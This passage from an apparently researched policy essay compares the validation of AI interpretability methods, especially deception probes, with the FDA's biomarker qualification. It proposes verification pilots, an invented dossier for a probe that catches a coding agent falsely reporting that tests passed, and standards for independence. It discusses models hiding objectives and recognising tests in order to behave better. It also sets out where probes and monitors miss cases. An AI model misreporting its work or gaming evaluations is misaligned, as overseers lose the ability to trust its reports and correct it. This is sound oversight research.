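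As with AuditBench, the altered models may be a poor guide to natural faults, even if the trial's statistics are good. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises the same doubt and measures how much a tool helps another AI agent predict a model's behaviour. Organisers of a blind trial could add such tasks on unaltered models, since they can check many predictions by running the model. This would provide many natural cases, though mostly of ordinary behaviour rather than deception.

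### Qualification by an outside body

Interpretability has no equivalent of the FDA's qualification of biomarkers. The most detailed proposal is Seth and Sankarapu's pilot, which would check one claim about one model:

1. The developer supplies a probe, an experiment that identifies which parts of the model produce the behaviour, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training.
2. An independent body sets minimum scores beforehand. The developer and verifier may agree on higher ones but not lower ones.
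3. The verifier repeats the work on secure hardware that keeps the model's weights secret, within a fixed computing budget.
4. The verifier publishes the outcome, even if it could not reproduce the results.

Seth and Sankarapu think parts of this are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not for the largest ones. To qualify a method for general use, a body would also have to repeat the process on models from several developers.

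The pilot would score the probe by the area under the ROC curve, as toxicologists do with kidney markers, and the proposed minimum is 0.95. If the scores for honest and deceptive answers follow bell curves with the same spread, a probe that just meets this minimum would catch only half of the deceptive answers when set to wrongly flag 1% of honest ones. The study behind the proposed figure reported catching 95–99% at that false alarm rate. A better rule would set a minimum share of deceptive answers caught at a stated false alarm rate.

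Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that a result can be reproducible but irrelevant to safety. An earlier paper, *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025), calls for certification bodies and insurers to use interpretability evidence, but warns of "explanation theater", meaning compelling accounts that fail under scrutiny. The pilot addresses this by requiring three kinds of evidence to agree. That helps, but all three could agree on a wrong answer if they use the same mislabelled examples.

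The pilot also covers only properties that a verifier can check on examples, such as refusing to help make a biological weapon. Seth and Sankarapu argue that internal evidence is most necessary for showing that a model has no hidden objective. The pilot would exclude that claim because nobody has a labelled collection of real hidden objectives to check against, so it would start with the claims that least need internal evidence.

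An outside body needs legal authority as well as technical skill. In Pink Sheet's *AI Assurance Lab Concept Leaves Potential Regulatory Gap*, an FDA official says the agency has no authority over the independent laboratories that might check medical AI before companies submit it. If developers could choose among unsupervised laboratories, they would have a reason to pick the most lenient one.

### A one-page dossier for a deception probe

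Suppose a company's coding agent writes a short report after each task, and sometimes reports that the software passed its tests when the agent had just seen it fail. The company wants to use a probe to find such reports. The FDA's March 2026 draft lists four features of validation for a new drug test, and the invented dossier below follows them. The second row replaces human biological relevance with relevance to the deployed model, which the FDA has not proposed.

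| Feature | Entry in the dossier |
| --- | --- |
| Context of use | The probe reads the activations of agent version 4.2 while it writes its report, and selects reports for staff to check. A flag does not prove dishonesty. The absence of flags does not support a release. |
| Relevance to the deployed model | The company trained the probe on this version, with the instructions and tools that engineers use. Logs show what the agent saw before it wrote. Suppressing the pattern that the probe detects makes false reports rarer. Honest conversations about lying do not set it off. |
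| Technical characterisation | The company fixed the threshold before testing. The probe flagged 180 of 200 false reports from copies trained to lie, 60 of 100 false reports from normal use, and 60 of 3,000 true reports. An outside laboratory rebuilt the probe and got similar results. The figures expire if the weights, instructions or tools change. |
| Fit-for-purpose | An AI monitor that reads only the agent's text caught 55 of the same 100 false reports from normal use. The two methods together caught 78. Staff can check 400 reports a week. |

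The company should report the probe's sensitivity separately for planted and natural false reports. The probe caught 90% of the planted cases but only 60% of the natural ones, which are the kind staff will see, so the combined figure of 80% would overstate its sensitivity in use. The expiry rule is equivalent to the FDA's request for evidence that a test stays stable over time and with new batches of cells.

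If the agent writes 10,000 reports a week and 2% are false, the probe will flag 120 of the 200 false reports and 196 of the 9,800 true ones. Staff have time to check all 316 flagged reports, about 38% of which will be false. The probe will miss the other 80 false reports. The logs can't show whether the agent meant to mislead anyone, so the dossier supports a claim about reports that contradict the record but not about the agent's goals.

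### How the required evidence grows

The FDA already relates evidence to its role when companies use AI to produce data for drug applications. According to pharmaphorum's *Regulating the invisible hand*, the agency's draft framework bases the risk of an AI model on how much harm an error could do and how far the decision depends on the model. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* adds whether anyone could reverse the harm. The FDA's draft on new methods also distinguishes a test that complements a traditional method from one that replaces it. An interpretability method could have three roles:

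| Role | Evidence needed | Is the invented dossier enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt further investigation | Flags contain far more real cases than a random sample, and staff can check them all | Yes |
| Support other evidence | Outside teams reproduce the results on natural cases, and the method catches cases that other methods miss | Nearly |
| Replace a behavioural test | The method does at least as well on natural cases, in blind trials, with a new check for each model version | No |

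In the first role, a missed case does little harm because the other safeguards continue as before. About 38% of the reports the probe flags are false, compared with 2% of all reports, so the probe helps staff decide which ones to read.

In the second role, the absence of a flag also counts as evidence. The monitor alone misses 45 of the 100 natural cases, and the two methods together miss 22. A safety case could use that improvement, but with only 100 cases, the true share that both miss could be as high as about 30%. The company would need more natural cases and a fuller account of those neither method caught.

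Some proposals in other fields would accept certain methods only as supporting evidence. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) would include explanations of individual predictions in hospital safety cases on this basis. *Output Type Before Quality* (2026), on self-driving cars, proposes checking whether a method produces the right type of evidence before assessing how good that evidence is. Under its rules, a method that shows only correlations may support a causal claim but can't be the main evidence for it. A probe used without an experiment on the activations could likewise provide only supporting evidence for a causal claim.

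Replacing a behavioural test requires much more data. If the test and the probe each catch 70% of cases, a developer would need about 1,040 confirmed cases per method, in separate samples, to have an 80% chance of showing that the probe is no more than five percentage points worse. Developers would often have little reason to replace the test. Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient for showing bias or the presence of a capability. Replacement is more attractive when a model may recognise the test, but then the test is also a poor standard of comparison, like the mouse test for skin allergy. The developer would need to compare both methods with something better, such as logs from real work.

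### Where the comparison with toxicology fails

Toxicologists have decades of data on chemicals that are known to be harmful. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug reviewers usually know what could go wrong and have well-established measurements and probabilities for liver damage. AI developers have hardly any confirmed cases of a model secretly pursuing its own goals. A stricter pass mark would not solve this, because a probe that finds 99% of planted lies may still miss most natural ones. Developers need different evidence, such as cases of minor dishonesty that they can confirm from logs and successful predictions about untried cases. They should make narrower claims until they have this evidence.

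Regulators can accept a drug without knowing how it works because clinical trials show whether patients improve. In Pink Sheet's *AI And The 'Black Box' Problem*, an FDA official points out that doctors use SSRI antidepressants without knowing how blocking the reuptake of serotonin relieves depression. The nearest equivalent of a trial for an AI model is a test of its behaviour, which becomes unreliable if the model, unlike a chemical, recognises the test and behaves better because of it. This difference weakens the common argument that regulators needn't ask for explanations of AI because they accept drugs without them.

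Standards for AI therefore have to be stricter in requiring that someone try to defeat the method before anyone relies on it. In Taylor and colleagues' practice round, the opposing team made only a token effort, and the auditors' simpler methods mostly worked, though they missed one model. Those methods failed in the final round, when the opposing team tried hard. Organisers would also have to keep some test models secret because, while a chemical stays the same after its results are published, a developer could train a new model to pass a published test.

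Regulators need faster procedures for AI because models change quickly. Getting a biomarker plan accepted by the FDA seems to take four years or more, and a company that released a new model every six months would replace its model eight times in four years. A regulator could instead qualify the procedure for building a probe and require a short test on each new model, using both natural and planted cases. If the new probe failed, the developer could use it only to prompt investigations until someone found out why it failed. Seth and Sankarapu hope that by 2028 a verifier could complete an audit in 72 hours. That might be realistic for repeating a fixed analysis, but it leaves little time to investigate a surprising result.

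Drug companies also test their own products, so regulators already deal with this conflict of interest. But an outside laboratory can often buy a chemical and repeat the test, while outside researchers need the developer's permission to read a closed model's activations. Carpenter and Ezell point out that regulators can also see that a drug trial is taking place. An AI developer, however, can try 20 probes in private and report only the best one, much as a company could if it were free to choose among unfamiliar chemical tests.

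Interpretability evidence calls for stricter standards of independence. Developers should register the analysis in advance, report every probe they tried and let an outside team repeat the work. Lee and colleagues already include independence and reproducibility among the quality criteria for evidence in an AI safety case. Until outside access is routine, a reviewer could reasonably use results that only the developer has produced to decide what to investigate, but give them little weight as evidence that a model is safe.
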